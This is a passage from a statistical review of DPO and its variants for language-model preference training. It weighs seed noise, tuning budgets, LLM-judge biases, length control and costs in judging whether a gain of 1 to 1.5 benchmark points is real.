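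Li's data also provide some evidence that the variants differ. If all the methods except SimPO and AlphaPO were equally good, the variation between runs would give their 18 averages a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, but the actual figure is 2.4. An analysis of variance, which compares these two kinds of spread, would put the probability of getting such a result by chance well below 0.1%.

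A less strict correction limits the expected share of false positives among the results called significant. At a limit of 10%, ORPO and DPOP would count as better than DPO, and SimPO and AlphaPO as worse. At 5%, only SimPO would still differ significantly from DPO. Some of ORPO's lead probably comes from singling out the top scorer, because the best of 19 equally good methods would on average score 1.9 points above the typical one.

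However, these calculations assume that the five runs are independent, and 12 methods have identical training losses across their runs, which suggests that many weren't. If each of those methods was trained only once, its average also includes the chance variation from that training run. Given the seed standard deviation of 1.6 points in Li's corrected reruns, this variation in up to 12 of the 18 averages could account for about 30% of the variance among them. The evidence that the methods differ is therefore weaker than the analysis of variance suggests. The power calculation may also be too optimistic, since evaluating the same trained model repeatedly doesn't reduce the chance variation from its training.

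### Default settings and SimPO's reversal

Li didn't tune the variants, arguing that practitioners often use a method's published defaults and that tuning would be unlikely to change the conclusion. But Li ran SimPO with a β of 0.1 and a γ of 0.5, which aren't the settings its creators recommend. They searched β between 2.0 and 2.5.

The low β makes SimPO's margin very hard to reach, because the gap in average log-probability per token has to be at least γ/β. Li's settings require a gap of 5, so the preferred answer's tokens have to be about 150 times as likely, on average, as the rejected answer's. The usually recommended ratio of 0.5 requires them to be only 1.6 times as likely. Because the required gap is so large, the loss keeps pushing the model to widen the gap on nearly every pair throughout training, including pairs the model already ranks correctly.

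This may explain why SimPO did so badly at 1.5B, although Li didn't test other values of β and γ. With the same values, SimPO was the best method at 7B, scoring 85.8% against 83.9% for DPO. Li used LoRA at 7B and full fine-tuning at 1.5B, but the two gave similar results at 3B, so Li attributes the reversal to model size.

SimPO's lead at 7B also depends on Li's strict rule about answer format. Under the looser rule, which accepts an answer anywhere in the text, DPO leads by 85.0% to 81.0%, twice SimPO's margin under the strict rule. Li attributes the change in ranking partly to SimPO's well-formatted answers. Neither SimPO's weak result at 1.5B nor its lead at 7B is good evidence of how it performs when properly tuned.

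### Eight losses after a broad search

In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) tuned every method they compared. They trained Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback pairs, after supervised fine-tuning on another dataset. They tried at least six values of β for each of eight losses, usually with four learning rates. DPO had 24 settings, but SimPO had only seven at 8B because they used a single learning rate for it. They report no repeated training runs.

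The losses fall into two groups. A pairwise loss, such as DPO's, depends on the difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers. A pointwise loss raises the preferred answer's score and lowers the rejected answer's score without comparing the two. The table gives results for the 8B model.

| Method | Type | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | AlpacaEval 2, raw (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
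|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | pairwise | 26.8 | 23.7 | 19.0 |
| IPO | pairwise | 28.2 | 24.4 | 19.1 |
| SimPO | pairwise | 27.7 | 25.6 | 21.5 |
| ORPO | pairwise | 28.3 | 28.6 | 20.9 |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 23.2 | 19.0 | 17.3 |
| NCA | pointwise | 23.2 | 18.7 | 15.1 |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 23.2 | 18.9 | 15.2 |
| ASFT | pointwise | 20.8 | 16.3 | 13.5 |

The three other pairwise methods scored 0.8 to 1.4 points higher than DPO on the length-controlled measure, which is close to the gain in the running example. The raw win rates have a standard error of about 1.3 points. If the length-controlled scores are about as noisy, these leads are roughly one standard error or less, without counting variation between training runs. On the 3B model, DPO had the highest length-controlled score of the eight methods, ahead of IPO by 0.2 points, ORPO by 0.8 and SimPO by 0.9, and all eight were within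 1.1 points. On a summarisation task, seven of the eight won between 90% and 93% of comparisons with the dataset's own summaries, and ASFT won 87%.

SimPO's result at 8B is somewhat better than it looks, because fewer settings were tried for it than for DPO. If all settings were equally good, the larger search would have given DPO an advantage of up to about 0.7 points by chance. Even so, SimPO's 0.8-point lead is much smaller than the 5.3-point lead that Meng and colleagues measured on Mistral-7B-Instruct. One possible reason is that they tried no value of DPO's β below 0.01, while the best value in the new search was 0.003. The models also differ, so β may not explain the whole gap.

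Gorbatovski and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why the losses might perform alike. For a single pair, the gradient of the DPO loss is

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\big[1-\sigma(\beta\Delta)\big]\,\nabla\Delta, \qquad \Delta = s(y_w)-s(y_l)$$

As β approaches zero, the bracket approaches ½ for every pair, so the update simply pushes the two answers' scores apart. The pointwise APO-Zero loss is −σ(βs(y_w)) + σ(βs(y_l)). The slope of σ near zero is ¼, so its gradient in the same limit is −(β/4)∇Δ, which has the same direction as DPO's gradient but a different size. Gorbatovski and colleagues prove similar results for IPO, SimPO, NCA and Cal-DPO.

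The proof applies only while β multiplied by the scores stays close to zero. In training, the scores can grow too large for this to hold, and the losses then weight pairs differently. A pointwise loss also gives little weight to a preferred answer once that answer's score is high, even if the rejected answer scores higher. The equal limits therefore make similar results plausible but don't guarantee them.

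At 8B, every pairwise method beat every pointwise method on all three scores. If the two types were equally good, the chance of this on any one score would be 1 in 70. The average length-controlled scores of the two groups differ by 5.1 points. Each average covers four training runs, so with a seed standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference would have a standard error of about 1.1 points from training randomness alone.

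The search may still have favoured one group. APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO did best at the lowest learning rate tried, 0.0000003, and DPO and IPO did best at the highest, 0.000001, so all five might have improved with a wider search.

### When an added hyperparameter did help

Gorbatovski and colleagues also provide some of the clearest evidence that a new hyperparameter can be useful. The original ORPO and ASFT losses combine supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answer with a preference term, and have no β. Gorbatovski and colleagues replaced the fine-tuning part with a separate, earlier stage of supervised fine-tuning and multiplied the scores in the preference term by β. Setting β to 1 leaves the preference term unchanged.

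For 8B models, tuning β raised the length-controlled win rate by 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT, compared with fixing β at 1 and tuning only the learning rate. On the summarisation task, the gains were 7.0 and 43.4 points. Choosing the best of 24 settings instead of four could add about one point on AlpacaEval 2 by chance, so most of the improvement is probably real.

With an added β, ORPO performed about as well as DPO and the other pairwise methods, which already had one. ASFT improved more but still scored lowest. Both losses had lacked a way to control how strongly they optimise preferences, and β provided it. A team that adds a second or third hyperparameter to DPO can't assume it will help as much.

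Removing the fine-tuning term from the loss mattered more for ORPO. In an experiment that used UltraFeedback for both stages, ORPO after separate fine-tuning reached 13.4% with the term and 24.1% without it, compared with 23.4% for DPO.

ORPO's success in Li's study may come from the same part of the loss. In Li's corrected reruns at 1.5B, supervised fine-tuning alone was the best offline method (one that trains on a fixed dataset), with 54.4%. ORPO scored 53.9% in the larger comparison. Training directly on correct answers seems to have worked well for that model on grade-school mathematics. That would explain why the same structural change helped in one study and hurt in the other, although neither study tested this.

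### Other comparisons with tuned methods

Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, compared a wider range of methods, including reinforcement learning. They trained a two-billion-parameter Gemma model on summarisation and on the Anthropic Helpfulness/Harmlessness task, which uses human judgements of assistants' answers. Their version of DPO collected new preferences during training instead of using a fixed set. For each method, they searched a grid of three hyperparameters with three values each, or 27 combinations. They ran more than 3,500 training runs in total but report no repeats with different seeds.

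A larger Gemma model compared each model's answers on 200 prompts with those of the version from before preference training. DPO won 69% of comparisons on both the summarisation and assistant tasks. IPO also won 69% on summarisation, but only 51% on the assistant task. KTO, which learns from single answers marked good or bad, won 57% and 59%.

With 200 prompts, a win rate of 69% has a standard error of 3.3 points. By the paired rule, the smallest detectable difference is about nine points. IPO's 18-point deficit on the assistant task is therefore hard to attribute to the choice of prompts, but a difference of 1.3 points would be too small to detect. Spangher and colleagues also put the judge's accuracy at 70%. If its errors were random, they would cancel more than half of a true 1.3-point difference, leaving only about 0.5 points.

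All methods in the hyperparameter search had a setting, α, for the strength of the penalty on moving away from the original model. DPO, IPO and DRO, another preference method, also had a second weight with a similar purpose. In seven of nine cases (three methods in three training setups), the best value for this added hyperparameter was zero, which switched it off, probably because α already served that purpose.

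An older comparison used the same mathematics benchmark as Li, GSM8K, but ranked the methods differently. In *PORT*, Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2024) trained Falcon2-11B to prefer correct reasoning steps over copies with randomly changed digits, tuning each method separately. DPO scored 58.9%, compared with 56.4% for IPO, 55.4% for ORPO and 54.6% for KTO. Supervised fine-tuning alone scored 55.4%, so ORPO and KTO did not improve on it.

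If the choice of test problems were the only source of noise, the standard error of these differences would be about 1.35 points, and DPO's 3.5-point lead over ORPO would be fairly convincing. But if each score comes from one training run and the seed standard deviation is 1.6 points, as in Li's reruns, training noise alone gives the difference a standard error of 2.3 points, and the lead is only 1.5 standard errors.

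*Insights into Alignment* (Saeidi, Verma and colleagues, 2025) tested DPO and its variants on 13 benchmarks, starting from models with and without supervised fine-tuning and from one already trained to follow instructions. Its main findings concern the data and the starting model more than the loss. Small subsets of the training data often gave near-optimal results, and starting from the instruction-trained model improved truthfulness. According to Li, the study used neither repeated seeds nor a correction for multiple comparisons. Without such a correction, two equally good methods would differ significantly at the 5% level on at least one of 13 independent benchmarks about half the time.

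### Which differences hold up elsewhere

The next table collects results for the four variants that appear most often. Each number is the variant's score minus DPO's, in points. Spangher and colleagues' scores are the win rates given above, and Gorbatovski and colleagues' are length-controlled.

| Study and model | Test | IPO | KTO | ORPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, 1.5B | GSM8K | +2.6 | +0.7 | +4.1 | −11.5 |
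| Li, 7B | GSM8K | −2.5 | −3.6 | not tested | +2.0 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues, 3B | AlpacaEval 2 | −0.2 | not tested | −0.8 | −0.9 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues, 8B | AlpacaEval 2 | +1.4 | not tested | +1.4 | +0.8 |
| Spangher and colleagues, 2B | summarisation | 0 | −12 | not tested | not tested |
| Spangher and colleagues, 2B | assistant answers | −18 | −10 | not tested | not tested |
| Lahlou and colleagues, 11B | GSM8K | −2.5 | −4.3 | −3.5 | not tested |

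IPO, ORPO and SimPO each score higher than DPO in some comparisons and lower in others. The models, data and tests all differ, as does ORPO's loss, so these aren't exact replications. But practitioners who adopt a variant also use it on different models and data.

KTO gives the most consistent result, trailing DPO by 3.6 to 12 points in four of the five rows in which it appears. KTO learns from each answer separately, so this fits Gorbatovski and colleagues' finding that pairwise losses have an advantage. The exception is Li's 1.5B model, where KTO also led in the seed-corrected reruns. Gorbatovski and colleagues likewise saw no clear advantage for pairwise losses at 3B, and suggest that small models lack the capacity to benefit from them. The 2B results of Spangher and colleagues don't fit that explanation. Still, comparing the two answers directly, as DPO already does, is the structural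 choice with the best support across studies.

Length normalisation has weaker support. SimPO and ORPO used it in the 8B comparison. The paper's formulas normalise probabilities throughout, but the tuned β of DPO and IPO was hundreds of times smaller than SimPO's, which suggests that DPO and IPO summed over all tokens without normalising. SimPO and ORPO averaged 0.5 points more than DPO and IPO on the length-controlled score, 3.0 more on the raw score and 2.2 more on Arena-Hard. Longer answers may explain part of the raw-score advantage. SimPO and ORPO also differ from DPO and IPO in using no reference model, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of normalisation. Ahrabian and colleagues tested normalised DPO separately and found that its best result was nearly equal to that of ordinary DPO.

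Two further studies retrained several variants under matched conditions. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports experiments on four Mistral and Llama models, using Meng and colleagues' setup but different benchmarks. ORPO did best on tests of instruction-following, difficult reasoning and mathematics, but for chat models, different methods led on different tests. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) introduces SamPO, which reduces the influence of answer length on DPO's loss. SamPO's scores changed only slightly when it was rerun with other seeds, which suggests that some variants train quite consistently. The team that proposed SamPO did these reruns, so they aren't an independent replication.

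### What the studies support about 1 to 1.5 points

None of the four studies with usable error estimates could reliably detect a gain of 1 to 1.5 points. The last column of the table assumes 80% power. Except for Li's, the figures leave out variation between training runs, which would make them larger.

| Study | Settings tried per method | Test | Smallest detectable difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
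| Li, 1.5B | 1 | 1,319 problems, five runs | 4.6, or 7.7 with the correction |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues, 8B | 7 to 36 | 805 prompts, raw win rate | 3.5 |
| Spangher and colleagues | 27 | 200 prompts | 9 |
| Lahlou and colleagues | tuned separately | 1,319 problems | 3.8 |

These studies therefore neither refute nor support a small gain. We would expect Li's finding that no variant significantly beat DPO even if several variants were truly 1.3 points better. But nobody in these comparisons found a variant that beat a tuned DPO by 1 to 1.5 points and then confirmed the lead with new training runs.

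They also suggest that a small gain may not carry over to another setup. Even without its 18-point deficit, IPO's differences from DPO in the table above have a standard deviation of about two points. Much of that spread could be noise, and some may be a real effect of the model and task. In the running example, someone using a different model therefore has little reason to expect the team's 1.3-point lead to mean the variant will win there too, and would need to compare it with a tuned DPO on their own model and data.

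## Whether a benchmark point means a better model

If the variant's true win rate is still 1.3 points above DPO's on new prompts, with fresh seeds and an equal tuning budget, then the judge prefers the variant's answers slightly more often. The remaining questions are how strong a preference 1.3 points is and whether people would share it.

### The gain as a direct preference

AlpacaEval 2 compares each model with GPT-4 Turbo, but someone choosing between DPO and the variant wants to know how often the variant's answer would beat DPO's. The Bradley–Terry model behind the DPO loss can estimate this, with a single strength R for each model in place of a reward for each answer. On the Elo scale, which chess players use for ratings,

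$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_A-R_B)/400}}, \qquad R_A - R_B = 400\,\log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where p is A's win rate against B. DPO's 40.0% puts it 70.4 Elo points below GPT-4 Turbo, and the variant's 41.3% puts it 61.1 below. The variant is therefore about 9 Elo points stronger than DPO, which gives it a 51.3% chance of winning a direct comparison. In a thousand comparisons, the judge would choose the variant's answer about 513 times and DPO's 487 times.

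The same gain in benchmark points corresponds to a larger Elo difference near the ends of the scale. A rise from 10.0% to 11.3% is equivalent to 24 Elo points, or a 53.4% chance of winning a direct comparison.

The conversion assumes that results against GPT-4 Turbo predict results between the two models. That can fail if the variant has picked up habits that help against GPT-4 Turbo's answers in particular. The conversion also treats all prompts as equally hard. For a small difference in strength d, measured in log-odds,

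$$\text{gain in win rate} \approx d \times \text{average of } p_i(1-p_i)$$

where p_i is the chance of winning on prompt i. If all prompts are equally hard, the average is 0.24 and d is 0.054. If many prompts are nearly hopeless and others nearly certain wins, improvements on them hardly affect the win rate, so the same gain implies a larger difference in strength. With the U-shaped distribution of difficulty that Wang uses, the average is 0.12 and d doubles to 0.108. That corresponds to 19 Elo points and a 52.7% chance in a direct comparison.

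A team can avoid both assumptions by having the judge compare the variant's answers with DPO's directly, which takes 805 more verdicts. If difficulty varies as much as in Wang's model, this test is also about twice as sensitive as comparing two win rates against GPT-4 Turbo.

### How a score can rise without better answers

The variant's gain is only 0.054 in log-odds. Any habit of the model that makes the judge favour its answers by that much will produce the same gain, whether or not the answers become more useful.

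Length is the best-known example. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for spoken dialogue, language-model judges had a length bias of 17.3%, compared with 12.9% for human judges. People also tend to prefer longer answers, so some of the judge's preference may be justified. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2025) splits the win rate into desirability, which covers qualities such as correctness and doesn't depend on length, and information mass, the amount of information in the answer, which depends on length. In its controlled experiments, length influenced verdicts through information mass, so a longer answer may deserve to win if it tells the reader more.

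Judges differ in these biases. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found a length bias in three judges but not in a fourth, Skywork. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that the bias varies between model families, so a correction fitted to one provider's models may not suit another's. It also measured a style bias of 0.10 to 0.76, which could disadvantage models trained on text with little Markdown formatting, such as headings, bold type and lists. AlpacaEval 2's length control doesn't correct for style, so a variant that formats its answers more heavily can gain points without improving their content.

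Judges may also favour text like their own. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own outputs, and that GPT and Claude judges overrated other models from the same family. Controlling for length barely changed these estimates. In the usual setup, GPT models both rate the training pairs and judge the benchmark. A variant that fits its training pairs more closely may therefore learn more of the GPT models' preferences, and part of its benchmark gain may come from this.

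### What length control can and can't correct

The regression behind *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* can be written in simplified form as

$$P(\text{win on prompt } x) = \sigma(a + b\,\ell_x + c_x)$$

Here a is the model's strength against the baseline, ℓ_x measures how much longer its answer is than the baseline's, b is the effect of length on the judge, and c_x depends on the prompt. Setting ℓ_x to 0 removes the effect of length, so the length-controlled win rate estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as GPT-4 Turbo's. If longer answers had raised the variant's log-odds by 0.054 compared with DPO's, length would explain the whole raw gain and the two length-controlled scores would be about equal.

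To separate the model's strength, a, from the effect of length, b, the regression needs some answers that are longer than the baseline's and some that are shorter. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, point out that AlpacaEval doesn't check this condition, known in causal inference as positivity. If all of a model's answers are one unit longer than the baseline's and it wins half of the comparisons, then, ignoring the prompt term, we can conclude only that a + b = 0. A strength of −0.2 with a length effect of 0.2 fits as well as −0.4 with 0.4, but the first gives a length-controlled win rate of 45% and the second gives 40%. The same problem arises when nearly all the answers are shorter.

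D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suspect that this affected one of their own results. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct in several ways and also tested it on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. Supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers raised the length-controlled win rate by 7.0 points and made answers 1,883 characters longer on average. The model that did best on MixEval-Hard gained only 5.1 points in length-controlled win rate, but its best checkpoint gained 7.65 points on MixEval-Hard, compared with 2.45 for the fine-tuned model. The stronger model was apparently GPT-4 Turbo, so the judge's bias towards its own style may have contributed.

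The same table includes a gain closer in size to the running example. Training on that data with a loss called APO-down raised a model's length-controlled win rate by 1.9 points and made its answers about 10,000 characters longer. On one version of MixEval-Hard, even its best checkpoint scored 6.5 points below the starting model, though on a later version the best checkpoint scored 1.65 points above it. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues didn't test whether the length correction caused these mismatches, but a 1.9-point gain is hard to trust when the answers have grown that much.

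### R-DPO and the choice of score

*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), which introduced R-DPO and its length term α, reports a meaningful improvement in length-controlled performance. Kim and colleagues reprint results for Mistral-7B from the SimPO paper, with average answer lengths. The last two columns below show the Elo conversion.

| Measure | DPO | R-DPO | Difference | Elo points | Chance of beating DPO directly |
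|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 15.1% | 17.4% | +2.3 | +29 | 54.2% |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw | 12.5% | 12.8% | +0.3 | +5 | 50.7% |
| Arena-Hard | 10.4% | 9.9% | −0.5 | −10 | 48.6% |
| Average answer length (characters) | 1,477 | 1,335 | −142 | | |

The raw AlpacaEval 2 scores of DPO and R-DPO differ by two or three prompts out of 805, and their Arena-Hard scores by two or three out of 500. Neither difference is distinguishable from zero. Most of R-DPO's gain in length-controlled win rate comes from the length correction, which adds 2.6 points to DPO's raw win rate and 4.6 to R-DPO's.

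The correction raises a model's score when its answers are mostly shorter than those of the baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. In Kim and colleagues' table, the correction lowers only the score of a Llama model whose answers average 2,086 characters, the longest in the table. GPT-4 Turbo's answers are therefore probably around 2,000 characters long. So R-DPO's length-controlled score estimates how it would do if its answers were about 50% longer. DPO's estimate requires a smaller extrapolation.

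The table suggests that R-DPO's answers are about 10% shorter than DPO's and that this judge rates them about as highly. That is useful to people who want shorter answers, especially as the judge is probably biased towards long ones. The table gives no good evidence that the answers are better in other ways. Even the 2.3-point gain is only about two standard errors, before counting seed variation or the search over α. There is also no such gain on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where R-DPO scores below DPO by 0.2 points on the length-controlled score, 1.7 on the raw score and 0.1 on Arena-Hard.

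The two AlpacaEval scores can also move in opposite directions. *SP2DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives each preference pair its own β, based on other language models' ratings of how much the two answers differ. The paper compares the best version of this method with the best of three DPO settings, choosing both by length-controlled score.

| Model | Length-controlled difference from DPO | Raw difference from DPO |
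|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | +1.1 | +1.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.1 | −0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.6 | +0.1 |
| Mistral-7B | −1.3 | +1.0 |

On Mistral-7B, the same two models could support a claim of either a 1.0-point gain or a 1.3-point loss. On Qwen3-4B, giving each preference pair a random β produced a raw win rate of 19.3%, compared with 18.9% for tuned DPO. DPO's length-controlled score on that model was only 7.5%, so the result depends heavily on the regression used to control for length. He et al. treat the length-controlled score as the main one, but warn that it may still reflect the judge's preferences in phrasing and presentation. They call for human checks or a more varied panel of judges.

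### Agreement with human preference

The 0.98 rank correlation between length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and Chatbot Arena is the usual evidence that the benchmark reflects human preference. But a rank correlation depends mostly on large differences between strong and weak models. Imagine a list of 40 models in which the benchmark swaps first and second place, third and fourth, and so on to the end. Every model is one place off, and the correlation is

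$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 40}{40 \times 1599} = 0.996$$

The benchmark has got all 20 of these close comparisons wrong and still has a correlation above 0.98.

Agreement on individual comparisons is lower. According to *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), earlier research found that strong judges agreed with people over 80% of the time on general chat. At 80%, the judge would disagree with people on 161 of the 805 prompts for each model. If the disagreements were random, they would mostly cancel out, but a slight bias towards the variant could create its lead. Suppose people like both models equally, but the disagreements split 81 for and 80 against DPO, and 86 for and 75 against the variant. The judge then gives the variant ten more wins than DPO.

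An LLM judge can be consistent and still be wrong. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* describes two small judges whose ratings were highly repeatable but only weakly correlated with those of a human panel. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) notes that the well-known studies of capable judges don't establish whether smaller local models are as reliable, which matters to teams that replace GPT-4 Turbo with a cheaper judge.

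Judges' accuracy also depends on the task. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested 240 judge designs that rated sentences for sentiment and toxicity. About 67% differed significantly from human ratings, though only 7% were off by more than 0.3 on a scale from 1 to 7. Even with such small errors, a model ranking from a single judge design could largely reflect that design. In *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which covers marketing ideas, the rank correlation between judges and human panels was typically 0.35 or lower, and changing the judge often changed the order of the models. A judge can therefore grade individual texts fairly well but still be unreliable for comparing models as close as DPO and the variant.

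### Gains away from the training task

Even if people share the judge's preference, the gain may be limited to prompts like those in training. Li took 1.5-billion-parameter models trained on grade-school mathematics and tested them on other tasks, comparing supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and SGRPO, a form of reinforcement learning.

| Test | Lowest score | Highest score | Spread (points) |
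|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, the training task | SimPO, 38.7% | SGRPO, 58.0% | 19.3 |
| MATH, harder mathematics | DPO, 26.5% | supervised fine-tuning, 27.0% | 0.54 |
| Average of three general tests | SimPO, 59.0% | SGRPO, 59.5% | 0.47 |

At 7B, the spread between methods was 9.4 points on GSM8K and 0.71 on the general tests. Li concludes that the choice of algorithm matters mainly within the training distribution. The order of the methods also changed on MATH, where SimPO rose from last to second, but this may be due to chance. With 5,000 problems, a score near 27% has a standard error of about 0.6 points, which is larger than the whole spread between methods on MATH.

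The spread on MATH is 36 times smaller than on GSM8K, but we can't use that ratio to predict how much of the variant's 1.3 points would remain on other tasks. Much of the GSM8K spread comes from SimPO's poor score with unsuitable settings, and differences in answer format may have added to it. UltraFeedback also covers a much wider range of prompts than GSM8K, so the effects of training on it may carry over more to other tasks. The three general tests are multiple-choice, scored by the probabilities the model gives to fixed options, so they can miss changes in how it writes. Li's results still suggest that a gain on the training task is weak evidence of a gain elsewhere. They also show little harm, since no method lowered the 1.5B model's general average by more than 0.3 points.

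### Checks before accepting the gain

The team in the running example should first score both models with a second judge, preferably from a different model family than both GPT-4 Turbo and the model that rated the training pairs. If the second judge reverses the ranking, the original lead probably depends on the first judge's biases or on noise. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, combining three judges reduced the average deviation by 35% to 37%. Independent errors would give a reduction of about 42%, so the judges' errors seem to have been only slightly correlated on those tasks. Averaging would help less with judges that all favour length or heavy formatting.

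The team should report each model's average answer length and the share of prompts where its answer is longer than the baseline's. A share close to 0% or 100% means that the length-controlled score is largely extrapolation. The team can also compare the models only on prompts where their answers differ in length by less than, say, 10%. This comparison is noisier because it uses fewer prompts, but if a model's lead disappears in it, that lead may well come from length.

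Benchmarks in mathematics, factual knowledge and instruction-following can reveal losses that a chat benchmark misses, but mainly large ones. If DPO and the variant both scored 27% on the 5,000 MATH problems, the 95% interval would still include a loss of about 1.2 points.

The most direct check is a blind human comparison, in which people see the two answers in random order without knowing which model wrote them. For an 80% chance of detecting a 51.3% preference, the team needs

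$$N = \frac{2.8^2 \times 0.25}{0.013^2} \approx 11{,}600$$

comparisons. At three minutes each, that is 580 hours of reading. The number changes quickly with the strength of the preference:

| People's preference for the variant | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 50.8% | 31,000 |
| 51.3% | 11,600 |
| 52.7% | 2,700 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 200 |

The first row applies if the judge prefers the variant 51.3% of the time and people disagree with the judge at random on 20% of comparisons. The third row applies if people share the judge's preference and prompts vary in difficulty as in Wang's model.

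A sample of 200 can't confirm a small gain, but it would probably reveal a serious flaw that leads people to prefer DPO's answers 60% of the time. The team can also use a sample of that size to test the judge, by having people compare the answers to the roughly 194 prompts on which the two models' results differ. The ten-prompt lead comes entirely from these prompts. If people agree with the judge only about half the time, the lead is poor evidence that they would prefer the variant.

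## What the extra hyperparameter costs and when it is worth paying

Even if the variant in the running example really is 1.3 points better and people share the judge's preference, anyone who adopts it still has to find a good value for its new hyperparameter. A team that tries three learning rates with three values of β trains nine models. If it also tries five values of the new hyperparameter with each combination, it trains 45.

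### The price of nine runs and of 45

*The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2026) lists the total GPU time for its DPO experiments. Dividing that total by the number of configurations gives an average GPU time per run that includes evaluation, whereas Li's run times cover training only. The last column uses Li's price of about $3 per H100-hour.

| Model and preference data | GPU-hours per run | 9 runs | 45 runs | Price of the extra 36 runs |
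|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, 1.5B, mathematics | 0.33 | 3 | 15 | $36 |
| Li, 7B with LoRA, mathematics | 6 | 54 | 270 | $650 |
| Mahadik and colleagues, 4B, UltraFeedback | 20 | 184 | 920 | $2,200 |
| Mahadik and colleagues, 8B, UltraFeedback | 28 | 255 | 1,275 | $3,100 |
| Mahadik and colleagues, 4B, Dolci | 139 | 1,255 | 6,275 | $15,000 |
| Mahadik and colleagues, 14B, Dolci | 201 | 1,812 | 9,061 | $22,000 |

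Dolci is a newer preference dataset with about 259,000 training pairs, compared with the 60,000 that Mahadik and colleagues used from UltraFeedback. Each of their 4B UltraFeedback runs took 8 hours to train and 12 to evaluate. They scored about ten checkpoints per run on eleven benchmarks and used two judges for the chat benchmarks. Scoring only the finished models would probably take a little over an hour per run, which would roughly halve the total time.

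A variant can also change how long each run takes. Liao and colleagues measured training times on four A800 GPUs. DPO took nearly 8 hours, SimPO 6.2 and α-DPO about 10. SimPO is faster because it has no reference model. α-DPO takes about two hours longer than DPO in every run, even after the team has settled on a value for α.

### How DPO's existing hyperparameters behave

The landscape study covers Qwen3 models at five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and three Llama models. Mahadik and colleagues varied only DPO's learning rate and β. They tested the same nine configurations on every model, and one to nine more on the Qwen3 models. The benchmarks included four chat evaluations and seven tests with fixed answers, such as GSM8K.

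At 4B, the best configuration in a grid of 16 was about 295 Elo points above the worst, enough to win 84.5% of direct comparisons. DPO gained 176 Elo points over the fine-tuned model it started from, but the worst configurations scored below that model. The variant's lead in the running example equals about 9 Elo points.

Mahadik and colleagues trained each configuration with one seed, but noise can't explain a range of 295 Elo points. The best and worst of 16 equally good configurations would lie about 3.5 standard deviations apart, so the noise would need a standard deviation of about 84 points to produce that range. That is roughly 12 points of win rate, far more than the seed variation measured in any of the earlier studies. But the range includes configurations that a competent team would discard, so a team that has already tuned DPO can't expect to gain anything like 295 points from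 more tuning.

The next table shows how much the best choice depends on the model, the data and the benchmark. Regret is 0 for the best configuration in the comparison and 1 for the worst. The last column compares the ranking of configurations after about 30% of training with the final ranking.

| Qwen3 size | Best learning rate for chat (millionths) | Best learning rate for fixed answers (millionths) | Regret from using the best Dolci configuration on UltraFeedback | Rank correlation at 30% of training |
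|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 8 | 4 | 0.00 | 0.85 |
| 1.7B | 4 | 8 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| 4B | 0.4 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| 8B | 0.4 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 14B | 0.4 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.63 |

At 8B and 14B, the best configuration for Dolci was the worst of the nine for UltraFeedback, and vice versa. Training length may explain part of this. The UltraFeedback runs had 469 updates and the Dolci runs 2,031, so a higher learning rate could have compensated for the shorter training. Many of the best values were at the edge of the range tried, so the optimum may lie outside it.

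Configurations didn't transfer reliably between model sizes either. On the chat benchmarks, the 0.6B and 1.7B models ranked the nine shared configurations similarly, with a correlation of 0.70, and the rankings from the three larger models were also similar. But all six correlations between a small model and a larger one were negative, from −0.13 to −0.72. With only nine configurations, two unrelated rankings would have a correlation of about 0.7 or more, in either direction, 5% of the time. So the evidence that the ranking reverses with size is weak, but there is no sign that a small model can be used to choose configurations for a large one.

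The ranking of configurations can change sharply with model size. Across all eleven benchmarks, the best of the nine configurations at 1.7B had a learning rate of 0.000004 and a β of 0.01. The same configuration was almost the worst at 4B, where the best had half that learning rate and the same β. The 4B model may have a sharp limit between the two learning rates, or one of the two runs may have been unusually lucky or unlucky. Repeating both 4B runs with new seeds would help to settle which explanation is right.

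Validation loss, the DPO loss on held-out preference pairs, was a poor way to choose a configuration. Choosing the one with the lowest loss gave an average regret of 0.62 on the chat benchmarks and 0.50 on the fixed-answer tests, and at 0.6B the lowest-loss configuration was the worst for chat. β is part of the loss formula, so losses at different values of β aren't directly comparable. But even among configurations with the same β, the correlation between validation loss and overall benchmark performance ranged from −0.67 to 0.67, depending on model size.

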